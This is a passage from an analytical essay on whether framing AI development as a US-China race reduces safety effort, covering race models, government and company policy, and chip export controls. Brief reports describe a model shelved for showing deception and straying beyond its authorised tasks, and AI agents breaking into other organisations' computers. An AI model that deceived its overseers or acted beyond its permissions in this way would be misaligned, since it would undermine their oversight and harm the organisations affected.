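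Warnings of danger usually shorten the race in this model, because firms stop sooner when the hazard is higher. In a variation that Fudenberg and Koh describe, existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, so firms respond to how fast the hazard is growing instead of how high it is. Raising the overall level of danger then prolongs the race, because firms that expect to be ruined anyway have little left to protect. An official who tries to slow a race by suggesting that disaster is almost inevitable could therefore prolong it.

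The assumption that stopping is permanent is unrealistic for governments, which could restart a programme. The paper notes that if firms can resume, the threat of doing so might support stopping earlier, but it might also keep a race going beyond the old limit.

### Keeping pace with safety research

The second model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two firms choose their speed at every moment, so they can slow down, pause and resume. A safety threshold rises steadily at a fraction g of full speed. There is no hazard as long as the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Once that firm is above it, the hazard rises or stays the same as the gap between the firm and the threshold widens. Pacing means advancing no faster than the threshold.

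Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. With a constant hazard above the threshold, there are three cases.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is an equilibrium. Racing side by side makes both firms' profits grow faster than pacing does, and the extra growth outweighs the danger.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
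- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. The danger is now so great that a leader gains by slowing to the threshold for a while, even though its rival keeps racing and narrows the gap.

Suppose full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, its rival's progress lowers them by 10%, and safety advances at half speed. The firms then race if the hazard is below 5% a year and pace if it is above 10%. Between those levels, they may do either.

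Race framing can favour either racing or pacing here, depending on which belief it changes. If it persuades each firm that its own progress is worth 25% a year, the boundaries rise to 7.5% and 12.5%, which favours racing. But if it persuades each firm that its rival's progress does 15% of damage instead of 10%, the lower boundary falls to 2.5% and the upper one doesn't change. Racers who mainly fear each other's progress gain little by racing side by side, so they have more reason to agree to pace. In the 2013 game, by contrast, greater fear of a rival's victory never lowers the risk. If the frame raises both figures, either outcome is possible between 5% and 12.5%, so firms that would have paced at a hazard of 11% may now race.

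Pacing also depends on how long firms can hide their progress. AI companies use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay before a rival can see a firm's progress. A firm can use this delay to build a lead in secret, and it keeps much of that lead after its rival finds out and starts racing. With the example's original figures and a discount rate of 30% a year, firms can sustain pacing at a hazard of 6% only if the delay is at most about ten and a half months. At 9% they can sustain it with a delay of six years, and above 10% they can sustain it with any delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. Race framing would lengthen the delay if it encouraged secrecy.

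Emery-Xu and colleagues studied information about a rival's strength, not its pace, and found that revealing it can increase the danger when a small advantage usually decides the race. An inspector who confirms that two projects are keeping to an agreed pace may also reveal that they are almost equally strong. A verification scheme that reported only whether each side was complying would avoid some of that risk.

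The models also differ on the effect of safety research. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, faster safety progress favours pacing. If the threshold rose at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the boundaries in the original example would fall to 2.5% and 5%. In Stafford and colleagues' model of states deciding when to deploy a risky technology, safety research can increase the risk by bringing deployment forward. A state that would have waited while the technology was very dangerous may deploy it once it is only fairly dangerous. In Gan's model, more productive safety research made laboratories race faster, which offset between 26% and 34% of the gain, but the risk still fell.

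The models disagree because they assume safety research has different effects. In Fudenberg and Koh's model it raises a limit that firms can keep to without risk, while in Stafford and colleagues' model it makes an early gamble more acceptable. Whether a safety breakthrough calms a race between countries therefore depends on whether they can hold each other to a safe pace.

### Why one laboratory's restraint achieves little

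Gan quantifies the difference between racing and following a common rule, using a model in which three laboratories divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A laboratory that finishes earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of the three destroys what all of them stand to gain. Delay gives safety research more time to accumulate but also prolongs everyone's exposure to existing systems.

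In the model, racing laboratories complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If they follow a common rule that maximises their joint payoff, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 5.8%. Adding a 25% safety requirement would lower the chance from 75% to 54% under racing, and from 5.8% to 4.1% under the common rule.

These numbers are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. He then set the importance of arriving early so that laboratories in the model would choose that split. The 75% is therefore an assumption, and the model's result is how far the risk falls when the rules change. If racing carries a 25% risk instead, the common rule still reduces it, to 3.8%.

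The common rule also nearly halts capability research, allowing it only 0.06% of computing power. The takeoff finishes only because the stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. If the rule could delay the finish by no more than a year, the best version would leave a 47% risk.

Gan separates two reasons for racing. One is the contest for the prize, in which a laboratory that finishes earlier reduces its rivals' chance of winning. The other is the shared hazard, in which each laboratory's research adds to a danger that threatens all three, but the laboratory counts only its own third of that danger. The table shows what happens when he removes each reason.

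| | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both reasons present (racing) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| No contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each laboratory counts all the hazard it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither reason present (common rule) | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69-point gap has two causes, the contest and the laboratories' failure to count the full shared hazard. Removing the contest first closes 63 points, or 91% of the gap. Removing it after the laboratories already count the full hazard closes only 27 points, or 39%. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A laboratory that ignores two thirds of the danger needs only a third as much reward to speed up. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. When racing carries a 25% risk, that average falls to 44%, and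 the shared hazard explains more of the gap than the contest does.

Race framing mainly affects the contest. As with the value of a head start, a smaller prize lowers the risk much more than a bigger one raises it. But the shared hazard would remain without race framing, and it matters more in the lower-risk scenario. Gan's contest is also commercial, so a national race frame affects it only if it changes what the companies stand to win, for example by promising government contracts to the leader.

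One laboratory can do little by slowing down alone. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, its two rivals cut their capability research only from 50% of computing power to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. The careful laboratory's own work is safer, but a catastrophe at either rival would still destroy it. Gan therefore expects no slowdown from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, because it leaves each company free to choose its speed.

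Complete openness would work just as well as the common rule in this model. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full consequences of its own research. But publication would also help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. A government that thinks it is in a race with China is unlikely to allow publication.

A common rule inside one country faces the same objection, so Gan (2026) also models a pause between two countries in *Agreements Have a Clock*. In the model, the country behind advances through its own research and ideas that spread from the leader. Fewer ideas spread as the gap closes, so a leader that pauses stays ahead for longer than the size of its lead suggests. Cooperation can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from the agreement.

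Such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner, and the other has less time to respond. In Gan's example, cooperation is sustainable until month 18.9. That example uses a different set-up from the one with the 69-month takeoff, but it suggests that a long pause would need limits on chips or monitoring that improved as the pause went on. Race framing would shorten the pause further if it led either country to value cooperation less.

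### How to choose among the models

Which model fits better depends first on whether a racer could detect a rival's move and respond in time. If a secret project could finish before anyone noticed it, the 2013 game and its successors fit better, and restraint has to come from each side's own fear of disaster. The models with repeated choices fit better if building the decisive system takes years and rivals can track each other's chips, staff and releases.

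What might persuade decision-makers to slow down also depends on why they are refusing. Some may think the danger is small compared with the prize. They are in the RAND prisoner's dilemma or below Fudenberg and Koh's lower boundary, where evidence about the danger could achieve a lot but assurances about the rival achieve little. Others may accept the danger but expect the rival to race anyway. They are in the coordination game, where describing the danger more vividly may not be enough. They need a reason to believe that the rival would stop, such as inspections or visible restraint.

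The models also differ in whether the racers are states or companies. Emery-Xu and colleagues, Stafford and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues, and Roussel and colleagues write about states, as does Gan in his paper on agreements. Gan's model of three laboratories is about companies, as are both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, who suggest only in footnotes that their results might apply to the United States and China.

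Restraint is easier for states than for companies in some ways. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's models loses only its profits in a catastrophe, whereas a government should also care about its citizens' lives, and Fudenberg and Koh say that counting such losses would make pacing easier to support. Governments can also impose a common rule on their own companies. But restraint is harder for states in other ways, because no court can enforce an agreement between the United States and China, and a state that fears defeat can use sabotage or force, which a company in these models can't.

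Nearly all of these models also treat a state as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that American leaders face a presidential election every four years and may put the next one ahead of the country's long-term interest. A 69-month rule would outlast a presidential term, so a rival deciding whether to trust it would have to judge the next president too.

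## Checking whether the frame cuts safety effort

The race models show how a greater fear of losing could make governments and companies less careful, but they can't tell us whether talk of a race between the United States and China has already had that effect. Evidence for that has to come from decisions about safety measures and the reasons people gave for them.

### What would count as evidence

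A case supports the critics if a government or company weakened, delayed or dropped a safety measure, gave the race between countries as the reason, and had no commercial reason that would have been enough on its own. For instance, a company that cuts testing short to beat a competitor to market would probably have done so even if nobody had mentioned China. For governments, the last condition also has to cover political reasons, such as a general dislike of regulation.

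The second condition is too easy to meet, because people also cite the race when they have other reasons for their decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 95% of officials who were persuaded by the race would mention it in public, as would 80% of officials who wanted fewer rules anyway, because it is a popular argument. If the two explanations seemed equally likely at first, a public mention would raise the chance that the race made the difference from 50% to only 54%. A mention in a private memo would be better evidence. If 60% of persuaded officials and only 10% of the others mention the race in private, it would raise the chance from 50% to 86%.

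The test can also miss real effects. If race framing and commercial pressure would each have been enough to cut safety effort, the case fails the third condition even though the frame mattered. Officials also rarely announce the rules they decided not to propose. A case that fails the test therefore doesn't settle whether the frame cut safety effort.

### American government decisions

Officials and companies have used the race as an argument against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, collects their statements and calls the belief behind them the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that every extra month of speed helps national security more than any reduction in risk from oversight could. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing on "Winning the AI Race" in May 2025, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style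 regulations". Arbel and Tokson quote Vice President JD Vance's fear that if America paused for safety, Americans could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

Abiri argues that this sacrifice would not achieve its own aims, because it relies on three false assumptions. The first is that a lead lasts. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. The second is that rules greatly slow innovation, whereas research on environmental rules has generally found small effects on competitiveness. The third is that deregulation makes a country safer. He expects deregulation to expose everyone first to cyberattacks and disinformation, then to bioweapons, and eventually to AGI that nobody can control.

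In the 2013 race model by Armstrong and colleagues, precautions always slow development. If good rules slow it only a little, a government that scraps them gives up safety and gains almost no speed, and race framing does its harm by causing that mistake. But much of the research on how much rules slow companies comes from other industries, and a rule that held a model back for three months would matter a great deal to a company with a four-month lead. A short lead also makes racing less worthwhile, but in the 2013 model, when all the teams know each other's strength, a leader with a small margin takes less care.

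None of this establishes that race framing caused the deregulation, and some people who used the frame also favoured regulation. Abiri records that President Biden insisted in his January 2025 farewell address that America, not China, must lead the world in AI. In the same speech, Biden warned that AI without safeguards could create new threats. His administration had required AI companies to report basic safety information, and congressional Democrats argued that well-designed rules would help America lead.

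President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI on his first day in office. He called its requirements "onerous" and a threat to American technological leadership, so the case meets the first condition and arguably the second. It fails the third because Trump revoked dozens of Biden's orders that day, most of which had nothing to do with China, and he would probably have revoked this one even without a race.

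In June 2026 Trump restored part of what he had removed. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), a new order created a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before their release. Trump kept talking about a race, so the frame did not stop his government from adding a safety measure, though it may have influenced the decision to make the review voluntary.

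The AI Action Plan of July 2025 contains a similar mixture. Arbel and Tokson describe its calls to cut "red tape" and to remove references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal safety frameworks. Those deletions probably have little effect on the danger of losing control of AI. In the U.S. federal government's *Winning the Race* (2025), the White House also backed work that bears directly on catastrophic risk:

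- a research programme, led by the defence research agency DARPA, on controlling AI systems, protecting them from attack and understanding how they reach their outputs
- tests of the most advanced models for national security risks, led by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation
- a requirement that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

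The plan set no budget for any of these.

The administration removed an obligation on AI developers, while most of the measures it added or backed took them little time. This is consistent with race framing, because a government that wants to win can still support every precaution that doesn't slow its own side down. Such precautions could reduce the risk considerably, especially if researchers learn how to control AI systems reliably. But tests can't prevent the release of a dangerous model if companies don't have to pass them. An administration that just disliked regulation would also have made much the same choices. One way to separate the two explanations would be to check whether the administration has loosened rules as much in industries where nobody talks of a race.

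The campaign to override state AI laws used the race argument more openly. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill with a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Arbel and Tokson quote advertisements for the ban that said "we can't let China get the upper hand", and a lobbyist who said that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down". The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. In December 2025 Trump issued an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House (2026) then proposed a national policy framework for AI, which had not become law by July 2026.

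The race was one of the stated reasons for the campaign, but companies also had an ordinary commercial reason to support it, since one set of rules costs less to follow than fifty. When Google asked the government to override state laws on advanced models, it said this would both protect national security and help American innovation. The campaign had also achieved less than its backers wanted. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, still refers to separate compliance work for laws such as California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic AI risk. The Senate vote suggests that the race argument has limits, although senators had other objections to the ban, including the loss of state laws that protect children.

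Among the American cases, Hegseth's order to the military comes closest to meeting all three conditions. He accepted the risks of "imperfect alignment" to move faster, and a defence ministry does not compete for customers.

### The Chinese rules of 2023

Chinese leaders use race language too. In 2018 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, that China must occupy the "high ground" in critical AI technologies. In April 2025 he called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software.

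Abiri argues that this thinking loosened Chinese regulation. His main example is the rules for generative AI services that China issued in July 2023. The final version dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement and its clause that AI output must be truthful and accurate.

This case only partly meets the first condition. Regulators kept security assessments, algorithm filings and the duty to uphold "core socialist values". The accuracy clause had little to do with catastrophic risk, and companies could hardly have obeyed it. Licensing is more relevant because it would have given the state a chance to stop a service before launch.

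There is also little evidence about motive. Reuters reported that Beijing wanted to support the development of generative AI, which is as much an economic aim as a strategic one. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks lenient rules may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but that doesn't show Beijing relaxed the rules for that purpose. Abiri acknowledges that the Chinese record is more circumstantial than the American one, because Beijing makes policy in private. Like Biden, Xi combined talk of a race with talk of danger, warning in his 2025 speech that AI brings "unprecedented risks and challenges".

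### Company policies that depend on competitors

AI companies publish policies stating which safeguards they will apply as their models become more capable. Some of these policies let a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival's actions, so they are a natural place to look for the race's influence.

When OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if "another frontier AI developer" released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the danger had really changed and to announce any adjustment publicly. It also promised not to add meaningfully to the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

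Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version committed it to keeping the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from a more ambitious list of recommendations for the whole industry, and says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that some of these recommendations were unilateral commitments in the old policy. Anthropic kept other commitments unconditional, including defences against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons.

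The new policy also contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
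| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | To match or exceed those measures, and to delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

These promises resemble the conditional restraint in the models of trust, but none covers the situation where a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a race is most dangerous. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances, but doesn't promise to.

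The rivals in both policies are companies. Anthropic refers to "competitors" and "other relevant AI developers", and treats foreign states mainly as possible thieves of its models. Chinese and American laboratories would both count as competitors under either policy. Neither company makes its safeguards depend on which country is ahead.

Anthropic's stated reasons were also mostly about companies. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", but added that this situation had not yet arisen. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also had a great deal of money at stake. Seven months later, its leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation of more than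 $2 trillion, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

The revision therefore meets the first condition but not the other two. It shows how restraint can break down even without national rivalry. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not.

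Race framing may still have contributed indirectly. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that Anthropic also blamed a lack of effective regulation and complained that governments were putting competitiveness and economic gains ahead of managing risk. Race framing could plausibly have helped prevent binding rules, and so contributed to Anthropic's view that it could no longer bind itself. How much this matters depends on whether governments would have passed strong rules without the race framing. Congress has often failed to regulate technology companies for reasons unrelated to China.

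### Restraint in the middle of the race

Some companies have slowed down while politicians were telling them to win the AI race. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

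Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to a 30 November report by Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

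Amodei's decision shows that someone can accept part of the race frame, including the fear of a Chinese victory, and still think the United States should slow down. In 2023 he told Congress that a pause in American AI development would hand power to adversaries. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable. Yet he now wants laws that would require risk assessments and outside audits, place evaluators inside companies, prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of development. He also wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips.

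These decisions are evidence against the critics only if the companies had no commercial reason for restraint, and both had one. Their models had broken into other organisations' systems earlier in the year, and such break-ins can bring lawsuits and drive away customers. A delayed release also doesn't necessarily delay development, because companies use new models internally before they sell them. OpenAI's record is also mixed. Basu cites a New York Times report that the company's leaders dismissed internal safety warnings months before its agents started breaking into other organisations' computers.

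The government's own attempt at restraint was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use instead of "artificial intelligence" on the same day. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models:

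1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical dangers. They should also keep models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
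4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the whole process, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. If they carried all this out well, they could catch dangerous faults, especially if an outside auditor examined models during training as well as before release.

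But the Accord contains little that would make companies comply. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new legal requirements. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that it has no penalties and that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, adds that no public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that companies can define the scope and scale of their own oversight. The Accord also sets no limit on the speed of development, which is why Gan expected no slowdown from it.

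The signatories acknowledged that turning these measures into law might eventually make sense. Amodei called the Accord "a start", according to Basu, while Sacks presented it as proof that companies were already accepting responsibility.

The Accord counts against the strongest version of the critics' claim, that leaders who believe in a race refuse every safety measure. It fits a weaker version, that they accept only measures that don't force anyone to slow down. But domestic reasons alone could explain the Accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll from 17 to 20 September in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development. Trump therefore had a reason to promise safety before the congressional elections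 on 3 November, while his party's ties to the industry gave him a reason to keep the measures voluntary.

### Experiments that could isolate the frame

These cases provide only indirect evidence about the frame, because we can't observe what would have happened in 2025 if the president had never mentioned China. An experiment can create a similar contrast on a small scale by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same situation and comparing their decisions.

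An ordinary poll can't show how much mentioning China changes people's views. The 55% who favoured slower development might have been 45%, or 60%, if respondents had first read that China was catching up. The Change Research survey asked about the trade-off directly, and most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But without a comparison group that never hears about China, this kind of question can't measure the effect either.

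A survey experiment could compare four groups, who would read about a race, a shared danger, product safety, or no frame at all. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, when support for regulation is near 50% and the researcher uses the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 3.92/d²

people. Detecting a difference of five percentage points takes about 1,570 people per group, or nearly 6,300 in all, which a polling company could manage. But members of the public don't decide how long to test a model. If researchers could recruit only 50 officials per group, they could reliably detect only differences of 28 points or more, so a finding of "no effect" among officials would mean little.

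Games measure what people do instead of what they think, and some older experiments suggest that a game's name can affect how people play. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had American students play a prisoner's dilemma for money. All the students played with the same payoffs, but some heard it called the "Community Game" and others the "Wall Street Game". About two thirds of the first group cooperated, compared with about one third of the second.

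*Social Framing Effects* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2012) examined why this happens. It also found more cooperation under the friendlier name, but the difference disappeared when the second player could see what the first had done before moving, and when only one player had a choice. The paper concluded that the name changed what players expected of each other (trust, in the terms of the race models) rather than what they wanted (enmity).

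If the same is true of AI, race framing would do most of its harm when rivals can't see each other's decisions, and monitoring would reduce that harm. But this extrapolates a long way from students playing for small sums. Officials know far more about China than a student knows about an anonymous partner, so one word might influence them less, but they also hear "race" for years rather than once.

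In the experiment on falling behind in an AI race, players took more risks when they were losing. That result concerns their position in the race, not how the race was described. To test the frame, researchers would have to keep the payoffs fixed and change only the words, for example by calling the players "the United States" and "China" in some sessions and "firm A" and "firm B" in others.

Role-playing exercises such as Intelligence Rising, in which participants act as governments and AI companies, are more realistic. Researchers could run the same test with them by having some groups play with race language and others without it. But the players in one game influence each other, so each game counts as a single observation. With twenty games of each kind, researchers could reliably detect a difference in the share of games that end in catastrophe only if it were about 44 percentage points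 or larger.

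## Checking whether the frame hardens a US-China security dilemma

Race framing could also raise the risk by deepening the security dilemma between the United States and China, in which each side's efforts to be safer make the other less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Even if neither state is aggressive, each arms because it can't be sure what the other intends, and the other sees its new weapons as a threat.

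Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether states can tell offensive measures from defensive ones. For example, a state can't invade anyone with a fortress, so building fortresses instead of tanks shows that it wants only to protect itself.

| | Attack is easier | Defence is easier |
|---|---|---|
| States can't tell offensive from defensive measures | The most dangerous case: arming for safety threatens others, and striking first pays | Suspicion remains, but a state can feel safe without matching everything its rival does |
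| States can tell them apart | Peaceful states can show that they are peaceful, but an aggressor still has an advantage | The safest case |

Leaders act on what they believe about these conditions, and they can be wrong. In 1914 many European governments expected whoever attacked first to win quickly, so each had a reason to mobilise early. In the trench warfare that followed, defence turned out to be much stronger than attack.

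### Attack, defence and AI

Race framing implies that attack will become easier. If "whoever wins AI, wins", the leader will be able to overpower everyone else, and a state that waits may be left defenceless. Rendall and colleagues list reasons some analysts fear this. AI might find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, create an impenetrable missile defence, or help attackers invent biological weapons.

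James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AI will end the nuclear powers' ability to destroy each other. A defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its computers from outside networks or find other ways to deliver a bomb. An attacker could never test a disarming strike under real conditions. Fearon worries more that AI will help individuals and small groups make weapons of mass destruction.

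If Fearon is right, defence keeps its advantage in the case where losing it would matter most. But a government that wrongly fears a disarming strike may still act dangerously. Rendall and colleagues suggest that a weaker state might let computers decide when to launch its nuclear weapons, and point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. With cyberattacks, it is harder to judge whether AI favours attack or defence, because a model that finds flaws for a defender to fix can also find them for an attacker to exploit.

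Telling offensive AI from defensive AI is harder still. Satellites can count missile silos, but a trained model is a file that its owner can copy or hide. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but not whether its computers are designing medicines or planning cyberattacks. Even a government that could examine the model would learn less than it wanted, because tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often misleading.

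Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say this puts AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses are so entangled that inspectors would need access to a country's economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form an "AI cartel" to make military systems recognisable, for instance through distinct hardware or watermarks that others can verify. This would directly improve Jervis's second condition, but it would help less with a civilian model that a government could quickly turn to military use.

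For now, the US and China can't tell what AI the other is building, and experts disagree about whether AI favors attack or defense. Race framing therefore makes the security dilemma worse if it persuades leaders that attack will win.

### How a small loss of trust can start a race

A simple game shows how the dilemma works. Two governments each choose whether to hold back or race, and the table gives the value of each outcome to the government choosing.

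| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both governments like mutual restraint best, so neither is greedy. But holding back alone is the worst outcome. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. Restraint is at least as good when

4p ≥ p + 2, so p ≥ 2/3.

At 70% trust, holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7. If trust falls to 65%, holding back is worth 2.6 and racing 2.65, so the government races. It gains only 0.05 by its own estimate, but if its rival reasons in the same way, both end up with 2 instead of 4. A fall from 90% to 70% is four times as large, but the government would still hold back. Whether race language matters therefore depends on how close each government's trust already is to the level at which it would switch to racing.

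Trust can also fall without anyone changing their mind about the rival's goals, because a country's own rhetoric can make its officials doubt that the rival still trusts them. Suppose American officials think that China is 80% likely to want mutual restraint and, if it does, 85% likely to trust the United States enough to try it. They then expect restraint from China with a probability of 68%, which is just enough for them to hold back too. If they suspect that an American speech about winning has lowered the second figure to 80%, the probability drops to 64%, and they race.

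Jervis's two conditions change how much trust a government needs to hold back. If good defences raised the value of holding back alone from 0 to 1, it would need only 50% trust. If AI favoured attack, so that racing alone was worth 3.5 instead of 3, it would need 80%. If each government could see immediately whether the other was racing, it could hold back for as long as the other did, without guessing. The thresholds in Fudenberg and Koh's model were much lower than any of these because a lasting truce was worth far more to the firms in it.

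### Chip controls and China's answers

The United States first imposed broad limits on China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. China has often responded to new restrictions within days.

| American action | Chinese response |
|---|---|
| October 2022: restricts sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment | December 2022: complains to the World Trade Organization |
| 17 October 2023: tightens those limits | 20 October 2023: announces export permits for graphite, which battery makers need |
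| 2 December 2024: restricts memory chips used for AI and blacklists about 140 more organisations | 3 December 2024: bans exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which have military and electronic uses |
| 29 September 2025: extends trade restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | 9 October 2025: greatly widens its export controls on rare earths |
| November 2025: suspends the subsidiary rule for a year | November 2025: suspends the wider rare-earth controls |

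This looks like a security dilemma, because each government described its own limits as protection. But the last row doesn't fit a simple spiral, because when one side eased its controls, the other did too. The two governments also disagreed about how much they had settled. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its rare-earth controls, whereas DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the May 2026 summit, describes a suspension until November 2026.

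American policy then loosened further. The United States licensed ten Chinese buyers for Nvidia's H200 chip, under conditions that The Next Web describes as unusually elaborate. Sales to China could not exceed half of Nvidia's American sales, an American laboratory had to check each shipment, buyers had to rule out military use, and the deal included a 25% share of the revenue. In September the chips were still not moving (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A country that feared a future cut-off would do that, but the conditions also gave companies a commercial reason not to buy.

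On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the limits again. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from overseas data centres, which let them use advanced chips without importing them. AsiaOne reports that the new limits also cover chips in those data centres.

Four days before the announcement, an editorial in the state-run China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Xi still went ahead with the meeting and, by the American account, made new commitments on AI there.

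### Separating the controls from the language

Chip controls would alarm China even if no American official mentioned a race. They reduce Chinese companies' access to computing power, and a government that may lose a vital import looks for a substitute however the exporter describes its policy. The critics' claim depends on whether race language adds to that alarm.

The frame could harden the dilemma by making export controls look more offensive. Three weeks before the first controls, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The administration later described its controls as narrow national security measures. A Chinese official who remembered the speech had good reason to think they were meant to hold back China's whole economy.

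US rhetoric and export controls have not always changed together, so their effects can be roughly compared. Between late 2025 and the summer of 2026, the Trump administration eased some controls while continuing to talk about winning, and China eased its own mineral controls. China's sharpest responses, in December 2024 and October 2025, came days after new US restrictions, not after speeches. This suggests that the controls do most of the immediate damage. But tariffs and other trade disputes were also part of the bargaining, and rhetoric could have slower effects that this comparison would not capture, such as convincing Chinese planners that any relief from the controls is temporary.

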